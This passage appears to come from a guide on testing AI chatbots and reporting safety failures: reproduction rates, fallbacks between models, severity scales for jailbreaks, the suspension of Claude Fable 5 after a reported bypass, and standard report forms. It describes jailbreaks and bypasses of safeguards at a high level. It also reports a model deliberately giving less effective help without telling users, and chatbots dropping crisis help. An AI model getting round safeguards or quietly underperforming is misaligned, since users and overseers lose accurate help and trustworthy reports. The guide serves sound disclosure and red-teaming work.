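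Trying many wordings raises the chance that at least one will produce a failure. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of slightly altered harmful prompts, yet about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that got through. A researcher who searches for a wording that works should log every attempt, then test the chosen wording in a new series and calculate the reproduction rate from that series alone, because including the successful run that led to the choice would inflate the rate.

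Small samples can also miss real failures. If 20 runs produce no failures, the Wilson interval for the failure rate still extends to about 16%.

### Finding the part that failed

A model, its safeguards, an app and sometimes other companies' software together produce the reply a user sees. An outsider can often narrow down the cause of a failure by changing these parts one at a time.

| Possible cause | Observation that points to it |
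|---|---|
| The base model | The failure recurs through the API without added instructions or tools, and in different products that use the model. |
| A safeguard | A block notice or refusal code appears on some runs and is missing on others. |
| The app | The failure occurs in the app but not through the API, on the same day and with the same model name. |
| A connected tool or stored data | The failure disappears when the tester turns off search, files, connectors or memory. |
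| Another company's product built on the model | The failure occurs in that product but not in the provider's own app. |
| A fallback to another model | A notice, label or API field names a model that the tester did not select. |

None of these observations is conclusive. An app and an API can serve slightly different versions of a model under the same name, and a missing block notice might mean that a classifier failed or that the provider never built one for this topic.

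The app can greatly change how a model behaves, because most apps give it a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that precedes the conversation. According to Chauvin and colleagues, altered system prompts caused three incidents with the Grok chatbot on X in 2025. Grok's developer blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Two studies found marked differences in crisis help between apps and APIs. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API, although OpenAI offered that API model for evaluating the app's behavior. The study had only 14 conversations per condition, so the exact ratio is unreliable. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), none of thirty raw API responses included what the paper calls safety confirmation, though all four models gave it in at least one consumer interface.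 The gap is much smaller for ordinary benchmark questions, where Wang, Baumann and colleagues, in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), measured average accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. If the researcher first saw that crisis help was missing in an app, the main test therefore belongs in that app, and API responses that include such help would not refute the failure.

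### Fallbacks, visible and silent

Claude Fable 5 runs classifiers on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the Claude apps send a blocked request to a less capable Opus model by default. The app shows a notice and labels the answer, but the model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. A tester who overlooks this could attribute later Opus answers to Fable 5. Turning off automatic switching in the settings prevents this mistake, because a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The classifiers also read memory, search results, files and content from connected services, so something other than the tester's prompt may trigger a block.

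Through the API, a fallback happens only if the developer has set one up. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response's "model" field then names the model that answered, and "usage.iterations" lists the attempts. For about an hour after a fallback, later turns of the conversation can go directly to the fallback model without the usual marker between the two models' output. Anthropic recognizes the conversation by its content, so an exact replay from the same organization may also go directly to the fallback model. Testers should therefore check the "model" field on every response.

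ChatGPT's switching was less visible when OpenAI introduced it in 2025. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. The Decoder reported that users got no notice of a switch. In the crisis-help example, the router might have missed the distress and left the default model to answer, or it might have switched correctly to a model that then failed. Only the provider can tell which happened, so the researcher should report the model name on the screen without claiming to know which model answered.

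A provider can also weaken an answer without changing the model's name. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that at launch the model deliberately gave less effective help with some advanced AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", the company apologized and said it would make the restriction visible. A safeguard may therefore have intervened even when a tester sees no notice.

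### What a model writes about itself

A model's account of its own identity, instructions or actions is not evidence, because the model generates it like any other text and it can be fluent but wrong. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would tell users who asked which model was active. Such an answer may be correct if the app gives the model that information, but the user cannot verify it. It belongs in the record as chatbot output, separate from the model name that the app or API displayed.

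Outside records are more reliable than a system's own account of what it did. If an agent claims to have forwarded an email, the researcher should check the test mailbox. If a chatbot produces what appears to be its system prompt, the researcher can sometimes compare it with an official copy, such as the one Anthropic publishes for Claude. If the researcher asked the chatbot in the example why it offered no crisis line, its explanation would be plausible but unreliable.

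### The disputed Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports both sides. The hacker said they had bypassed the safety layer and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. They also published several screenshots and an alleged system prompt.

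Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Some coverage treated the jailbreak as undisputed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

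Part of the disagreement is over what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic uses the word only for methods that defeat its core safeguards, including the separate classifiers, and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. It described the hacker's method as coaxing the model to continue despite its own refusals, a long-known weakness of nearly all language models. If trained refusals count as safeguards, the method is still a jailbreak, though it may give the user little or no added capability.

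Fable 5 hands sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the hacker may have mistaken Opus answers for Fable answers, though other explanations are possible. Screenshots cannot prove which model answered, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's review of its own logs. If the hacker used the API, the raw responses would include the model's name, and their request IDs would give Anthropic specific records to check.

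## Judging how serious the failure is

The severity of a failure is how much harm it could do and how soon. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs can be more severe than one that occurs in every run. Providers need to estimate severity to decide which reports to deal with first, but the industry has no agreed method for doing so. In June 2026, the United States government and Anthropic judged the severity of one bypass of Claude Fable 5 so differently that all users lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

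### What makes a failure severe

A jailbreak can produce a fluent answer that is wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Because bomb recipes are hard to check, the team set models up to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had already found that existing tests gave jailbreaks much higher ratings for effectiveness than human judges did, because defeating a model's safety training tends to make the model less capable. The loss varies between jailbreaks, so a researcher can't assume that an answer is wrong just because a jailbreak produced it. If the rules permit, the researcher can put a difficult but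 harmless question in the jailbreak's format and see whether the model still answers it correctly.

An answer also has to be specific enough to use. *Quantifying the Unruly* describes how 0DIN's bug bounty program for generative AI scores outputs on accuracy, detail and usefulness. In its test on illegal drugs, 0DIN pays only for scores of 70% or higher, but suggests a lower threshold, such as 20%, for judging whether a safeguard works. An answer can therefore score too low to earn a bounty and still show that the safeguard failed.

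Breadth is the number of harmful tasks that one technique unlocks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Breadth matters most when an attack has several stages, because a jailbreak that helps with only one leaves the attacker to manage the others alone.

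To exploit a failure, a harmful user may need knowledge of the subject or experience with language models. Someone who knows how to break into networks may be bad at jailbreaking, and a skilled jailbreaker may not recognize a working attack. A failure is more serious if it requires neither skill, because more people can then exploit it.

Discoverability, or how easily others will find the same failure, depends partly on cost. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the attacks' building blocks came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. The same attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so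 FAR.AI infers a cost above $14,200 for those models. That estimate applies only to this search method. Five days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

The number of jailbreaks that work on a model is a poor measure of severity, because one that produces a new attack is more serious than 11 that produce tutorial material. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalog worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The decline suggests that the safeguards improved, although Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing.

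Severity also depends on who gets hurt. Most jailbreaks are dangerous because the user may harm other people. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, and in the crisis-help example the user may come to harm without any attack. A scale that measures help to attackers gives the last two cases no weight, so judging their severity requires different questions.

### Comparing the answer with tools already available

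Judging capability gain requires comparing the jailbroken model's output with what a harmful user could get without it. Researchers often report only the output, which leaves the comparison to the provider. A researcher can make a rough comparison as follows.

1. Pick out the part of the answer that would help a harmful user. A long answer may be mostly general background.
2. Look for the same information in ordinary sources, such as a search engine, a textbook or a standard security scanner.
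3. Put the request in plain words to an older or weaker model, if that provider's rules allow it. If the model answers, nobody needs the jailbreak to get the information.
4. Give each tool the same material and the same number of attempts. The comparison is unfair if one model gets the whole program and another gets only the faulty line.
5. Record the date, the versions and the results, and list any obvious comparison that is missing.

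For weapons that could cause mass casualties, the researcher should let the provider compare the model's answer with the best public instructions, because a file containing both would be more dangerous than either alone.

The result is rarely a clean yes or no. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a certain software flaw in 9 of 10 attempts and an older model finds it in 3 of 10. An attacker can run the older model five times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

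$$1 - 0.7^{5} \approx 0.83$$

or about 83%. If the attacker can check each result by running some code, the jailbreak saves a little time and not much else. If only an expert can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the jailbreak is worth more, because most of the older model's answers are wrong and the attacker doesn't know which to trust.

The same behavior can fall into different risk categories. Anthropic treats finding software vulnerabilities as high-risk when other widely available models cannot easily find them, and as low-risk when other models or tools already can. Its classifiers should block the high-risk requests, but it expects to allow many of the low-risk ones.

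### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for grading jailbreaks in early July 2026, when it brought Fable 5 back. It developed the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organizations use its most capable model to defend software. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

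A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same. | The output is at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability. | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack. |
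| Ease of weaponization | An attacker who knows the technique still needs skilled prompting and many retries. | The technique works on the first or second try, and the model does most of the work. |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. |

The reviewer scores capability gain first. If the score is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Without this rule, a famous one-line prompt that produced only tutorial material could look serious because of its scores on the other three axes. Capability gain is also lower if the jailbreak produces many wrong answers and it takes an expert to pick out the right ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

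If there is some gain, the reviewer adds the four scores to get an initial level. This level is a floor, so the reviewer may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The jailbreak exploits a basic capability of the model, and a fix will take a long time.
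- The jailbreak can be combined with other unfixed weaknesses to do more damage.

The one-way rule partly protects reporters, because a company can't lower a high score after seeing which of its products is involved. But it doesn't protect them from low scores on the individual axes. Capability gain takes the most judgment to score, and a zero on that axis decides the result regardless of the other scores.

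A finding's discoverability score is higher if the researcher posts it online than if they keep it confidential. This makes sense if the score measures present danger, since fewer people can use a secret technique. However, the score is a poor guide to the quality of the research, and the provider needs to reassess it if the technique leaks.

### The Log4Shell illustration

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate the comparison with existing tools. Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging component built into many Java programs, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a user jailbreaking a model into finding the vulnerability at different times.

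The same model behavior can be rated less serious as public tools improve. Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell flaw. A jailbreak that made a model find it then would have given an attacker a way into systems around the world before their owners knew of the problem, so the capability gain is large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that makes a current model find it has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

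The 2021 case also shows why reviewers need to be able to raise a level. If the jailbreak had worked only for Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, even though the damage from that one vulnerability could have been enormous. Anthropic's first reason for raising the score covers this situation.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two further examples. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, like those in common tutorials, as CJS-0.

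A severity level therefore needs a date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the same point about AI and hacking generally, since a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The moving comparison measures how much danger one more jailbreak adds, which a provider needs to know when deciding what to fix first, but it does not measure the total danger. If ten models all help with the same attack, each jailbreak scores close to zero while the attack becomes more common. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can move to another. If a rival's easily jailbroken model counts as an available tool, one company's weak safeguards make everyone else's failures look less serious. Anthropic includes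 weaker AI models in its comparison but does not specify whether it judges them by their normal behavior or only by their behavior once jailbroken.

### Amazon's report and the suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic drew up the scale after a dispute over severity. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was intended for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it.

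Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning.

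Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

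The case government officials made in the press rested on what the underlying model could do. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An administration official said other models did not pose this kind of threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

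An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy was in contact with officials after the company's researchers broke through the safeguards.

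In its defense, Anthropic reported that weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models it listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had given access only to routine defensive work. It classed the bypass as "minor", its term for a jailbreak that reaches only the safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

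Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, gave the closest thing to an independent review. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asked her to examine Amazon's report. She found the technique easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Unlike most other commentators, she had read the evidence, but she did so at Anthropic's request. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the jailbreak as minor at most, while acknowledging very limited knowledge of the specifics.

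Hall is probably wrong to blame the suspension on the jailbreak that the hacker Pliny the Liberator had announced publicly, since Anthropic, Axios and CyberScoop all trace the export controls to Amazon's report.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, and The Decoder notes that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

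### How the Amazon case would score

The Amazon finding's grade on the CJS scale depends almost entirely on the comparison with weaker models. An easy technique would score high for ease of weaponization and probably for discoverability. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, the lowest possible grade. Comparing a new tool with existing ones is a sensible way to judge it, but Anthropic helped write the scale and the finding is its own worst public incident, which is a reason to check the comparison carefully.

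Anthropic's published evidence covers the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It shows that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did there, but not the most that someone could have got from Fable 5 with the same technique. Testers could find that out only by trying the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models consistently miss. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to capabilities that weaker models lack, but its announcement includes no test of this kind. The announcement also omits how many attempts each model had and how much of the code each one saw. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That is some reassurance about the safeguards as a whole, though it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view.

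The government seems to have been worried about what the technique might unlock. That worry is reasonable when the model is unusually capable, because even a small gap in its safeguards could lead to something worse. But grading severity on that basis would make every bypass of a powerful model an emergency, including those that produce only textbook material. It is better to grade what the evidence shows and then test quickly whether the technique goes further. A researcher can help by reporting results, such as "the model found these three flaws," separately from concerns for the provider to check, such as "it might find much harder ones."

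### Later versions and adoption

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a reviewer scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three. The scores for how serious the jailbreak is and how likely people are to use it combine into a rating from low to critical. The outlet found the framework "strikingly similar" to the CJS scale but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to it.

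The Forum and Anthropic differ in some details. The Forum gives a capability gain of three when the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. It gives a scope of three when the technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A zero means that ordinary measures, such as the platform's own policies and standard security ratings, are enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless or that the provider should ignore it. This is a better label than Anthropic's "informational", which a busy analyst could take as permission to close the report.

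Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum is taking comments on its framework until 21 December 2026 and will test it on different jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware adds that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped Anthropic with the draft CJS scale, and OpenAI belongs to the Forum, but neither press account names a company that already grades incoming reports by the Forum's framework. Anthropic has proposed using the CJS scale to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, it promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

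A researcher can describe a finding along the four axes without waiting for a final version. The facts are more useful than the score, because the provider will assign its own score anyway.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize that arrangement, saying that companies grade jailbreaks by rubrics outsiders often cannot see, and that a top-severity finding at one company may hardly interest another. They also argue that companies have a motive to understate severity, because admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. They support the CJS scale and want other companies to help extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also propose that each developer publish its rubric and let an independent expert hear appeals. Under their proposal, if the company overrules the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics. Both find and report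 jailbreaks, so they have an interest in how companies grade them. Researchers have a motive to overstate severity, since a higher grade can bring money or attention, and this is a further argument for outside review.

### Failures that harm the user

Anthropic designed the CJS scale only for cyber misuse, and it doesn't fit failures that harm the user. In the crisis-help example, a chatbot failed to offer help in 14 of 20 long conversations after the user mentioned self-harm. No attacker gains anything, so the capability gain is zero and the finding would be CJS-0. A provider that applied the scale to every report would put a failure that might contribute to a death at the bottom of the queue.

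The best guide to the severity of a prompt injection is what the attacker can make the system do. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorized access or automated actions, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. An assistant that can only summarize a web page may mislead its user, while one that can also read and send email may leak private messages. Severity also depends on whether the assistant asks before it sends anything and whether the user can undo the action. If the attack also depends on a flaw in ordinary code, the provider can rate that flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software.

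For a failure like the missing crisis help, the researcher should assess the following.

| Factor | In the crisis-help example |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | The failure affects people who have just mentioned self-harm. Some may be minors, and some may have nobody else to talk to. |
| Possible harm | The user may not learn where to get help. At worst the user dies, though nobody can say how often a crisis line would have prevented it. |
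| Frequency | The chatbot failed in 70% of runs of one long script. The number of real conversations like it is unknown to outsiders. |
| Reversibility | The chatbot can offer help in its next message if the user is still there. A suicide is irreversible. |
| Other protection | The app may show a separate crisis notice, or a person may review the conversation. The researcher can record only what appeared on the screen. |

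Frequency is easy to misjudge, because the reproduction rate is only one part of it. The expected number of conversations in which the chatbot fails to offer help is

$$N \times s \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of long conversations, $s$ is the share in which the user mentions self-harm and $f$ is the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot has a million long conversations a day and one user in a thousand mentions self-harm. At a failure rate of 70%, 700 people a day would get no help, and at 5%, the rate in the short conversations, the number would be 50. The volumes are invented and the 70% comes from a single script, so only the provider can work out the real number.

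Frequency should not override the other factors. A failure that affects ten suicidal users a day deserves attention sooner than a chatbot's curt replies to a million users, which do none of them lasting harm.

If a jailbreak only produces information that anyone can find with a search engine, that is evidence of low severity. Anyone can find a crisis line that way too, but this is a weak excuse for a chatbot that fails to offer one, because a person in crisis may not think to search or may not have the energy. It is more useful to compare the failure with the chatbot's own behavior in short conversations, where it offered help in 19 of 20 runs. The comparison shows that the chatbot can give the right response but often stops doing so for the people who have been talking to it the longest.

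## Writing a report the provider can reproduce

A triage team usually wants to see a failure happen before acting on it and may have only the report to work from, so a good report lets a stranger repeat the test without asking questions. According to GitHub, a strong report needs only a short summary, steps with supporting evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve, because long background sections make the finding harder to spot. Reports of safety failures need a few more details because a model's answers vary and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, but most of these details fit on one line.

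### What each field is for

The first field identifies the system by the product, model name, plan, settings and access route recorded during testing. The provider's team can then test the same configuration and pass the report to the people who maintain it. The reporter should also give the country, because crisis lines and laws vary by location.

The date, time and time zone help the provider work out which version was running and find the conversation in its logs. A conversation or request ID is better because it points to one exchange. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, has an optional field for this ID.

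The summary describes in a sentence or two what the system did and under what conditions. The analyst uses it to choose a team and spot duplicates, so the reporter's theory about the cause belongs further down. Anthropic wants only one vulnerability in each report. It is sensible to report safety failures separately too, because a team that fixes one of two failures may close the whole report.

Reproduction steps start from a fresh session. Each step gives one action and the exact input, unless the input is itself harmful. Under Anthropic's bounty rules of 7 May 2026, a report without enough detail to reproduce the issue earns no payment.

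The report should state the reproduction rate, the number of attempts it is based on, and what the reporter counted as a failure. An analyst can use the rate to decide how many attempts to make. If a failure occurs in 70% of runs, three attempts will show it at least once about 97% of the time. If it occurs in 5% of runs, the analyst needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The report should then state the behavior the reporter expected and the rule the system broke. An answer, unlike a crash, may seem faulty to one analyst and acceptable to another, and a sentence from the provider's policy can settle the matter. The rule has to be that provider's own because companies have different rules. GitHub, for example, generally holds users responsible for prompt injection through content they chose to give an AI tool, whereas OpenAI pays for reports of some prompt injections against its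 agents. If no published rule covers the failure, the reporter should say so and explain the harm.

The team ranks the report against others in the queue by who is affected and how badly. Academic researchers who advised on FLARE-AI wanted severity ratings to separate harm to individuals from harm to society. FLARE-AI records severity and prevalence separately, so a reporter can describe a failure as both rare and severe. A severity rating without reasons is of little use because the team can't check it.

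Reporters often leave out the limits of their tests, perhaps because they fear weakening their case. But an analyst who knows that the reporter tried only the website won't waste time trying to reproduce the failure in the phone app. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, and the developers added one. "Unknown" is a better entry than a guess, because one wrong detail can make an analyst doubt the rest of the report.

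If the failure also affects other companies' systems, the provider may want to coordinate with them, so the reporter should name the other systems tested and the companies already notified. Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organization.

Publication plans affect urgency because the provider has less time to respond if the finding will soon be public. Organizations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for triage, but only two of the twelve reporting systems the researchers surveyed, CERT/CC's and Google's, collected it. Anthropic asks for publication plans in its policy, but its form had no field for them, so the reporter should put them in the description.

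Contact details let the provider's team ask questions and send the reporter the result. Only three of the twelve systems accepted anonymous reports. An anonymous reporter may be unable to answer questions, so the written steps for reproducing the failure have to be complete.

### The crisis-help report, in a weak and a complete version

The table shows two reports of the failure in the crisis-help example, in which a chatbot often stops offering help in long conversations. "ExampleChat" and its details are fictional.

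| Field | Weak version | Complete version |
|---|---|---|
| System | Your chatbot. | ExampleChat website, free plan, model shown as "Example 4". Memory and custom instructions off. Tested from the United Kingdom. |
| Time | Last week. | 3 to 5 November 2026, 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, alternating long and short runs. Conversation IDs attached. |
| Summary | It ignores suicidal people. | In long conversations, the chatbot often replies to a mention of self-harm without offering crisis help. In short ones it nearly always offers help. |
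| Steps | Talk to it for ages, then say you want to hurt yourself. | 1. Open a new chat. 2. Send the 40 messages of the attached long script one by one, waiting for each reply. 3. Read the reply to message 40, where a fictional user mentions self-harm without naming a method. 4. Count a failure if the reply offers no crisis line, emergency number or other way to reach someone who can help. 5. Repeat with the short script, which has the same sentence as message 3. |
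| Reproduction rate | Every single time. | Long: 14 failures in 20 runs (95% interval 48% to 85%). Short: 1 in 20 (1% to 24%). I fixed the number of runs beforehand and left none out. |
| Expected behavior and rule | Obviously it should help. | The reply should offer a way to reach help, as it does in short chats. Your safety page of 12 September 2026 promises this to users who mention self-harm. |
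| Affected people | Millions. | Users who mention self-harm late in a long conversation, possibly including minors. I don't know how many there are. |
| Severity | CRITICAL!!! | High, in my view. Someone at risk may not learn where to get help, and a suicide is irreversible. The failure happens without any attack. |
| Known limits | (blank) | One script and one fictional user. The long script is sad throughout, so mood may matter more than length. I haven't tested the phone app or the API. |
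| Other providers | Probably all of them. | I haven't tested any. |
| Publication plans | Fix this by Friday or I'll post it. | I'd like to publish a summary without the scripts and agree on the date with you. I have published nothing so far. |
| Contact | (blank) | Name and email address. I can repeat the test after you make a change. |

Both versions describe a real and urgent failure, but the provider probably won't act on the weak one. An analyst who checks it with a few quick messages will see the chatbot offer a crisis line and may close the report. The weak version also claims that the failure happens every time, which a single good reply disproves. By threatening to publish, the reporter could also lose the protection of a safe harbor such as Anthropic's.

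Someone who sees the failure once during ordinary use of the chatbot doesn't need to run 40 conversations before reporting it. "I saw this once, on this date, in this conversation" is a good report, and the provider can measure how often the failure happens. This report is better than the weak version because the person claims no more than they saw.

### The standard form proposed by Longpre and colleagues

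Reports would be easier to write if every provider asked for the same fields. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reports on general-purpose AI. Its 34 authors come from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the bug bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

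In slides for the machine learning conference ICML, Longpre and colleagues name three obstacles to fixing flaws: the AI field has no culture of reporting them, few channels exist for receiving reports, and outside evaluators lack legal protection. Some researchers therefore report nothing. Others email a developer, but their reports tend to disappear, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025).

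The paper calls for safe harbors and broader disclosure programs, and proposes a coordination center to pass on reports. Longpre and Appel describe the form's main contents, which differ in several places from Anthropic's minimum list for vulnerability reports.

| Information | Form proposed in 2025 | Anthropic's disclosure policy (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| System | The AI system concerned | URL or location of the vulnerability |
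| Time | Timestamps | Not listed |
| Description | Description of the flaw | Summary, type and technical details |
| Reproduction | How to reproduce the flaw | Steps, with scripts, screenshots or recordings |
| Frequency | Statistics on how often bad outputs appear for relevant prompts | Not listed |
| Rule broken | Policies that the flaw violates | Not listed |
| Priority | Tags that help decide what to fix first | Severity, and potential impact where applicable |

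Anthropic also asks for any recommended fix. Its vulnerability list suits a flaw in a website, but it omits the three items that matter most for a hosted model: when the failure happened, how often it occurs and which rule it broke. For jailbreaks and other safety issues, Anthropic provides no list and asks only for enough detail to replicate the problem. A reporter who includes those three items will meet that request more reliably than one who follows the vulnerability list.

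The paper argues for the form but doesn't test whether it speeds up fixes. Staff from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell reporting services, helped write it. Some evidence suggests that people can produce such reports. At a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, participants received a description of the model's purpose and limits, prepared statistically valid reports on a dedicated platform, and could take disputes to an independent panel. But these volunteers had far more help than someone filling in a web form alone.

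FLARE-AI, released in 2026 by a team that again included Longpre, turned the proposal into a working form. Existing forms ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on that of MITRE, an American research organization. Reporters told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply. The first questions cover whether anyone has already been harmed, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material, which the system does not accept.

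The required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Steps to reproduce the flaw and statistics on its frequency are optional. Leaving these optional makes reporting easier for ordinary users, but the provider may be unable to reproduce the failure if the reporter fills in only the required fields.

### Adoption so far

No provider is known to have replaced its own form with the standard one. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July as a working demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but this does not commit them to using the system. According to Longpre and colleagues, several of the organizations consulted have promised to connect to it.

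Public bodies have made slightly more progress on reports of AI incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has developed a common framework for these reports, and some governments, including the Dutch government, use it to share information internally. In the United States, a bill in Congress would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database.

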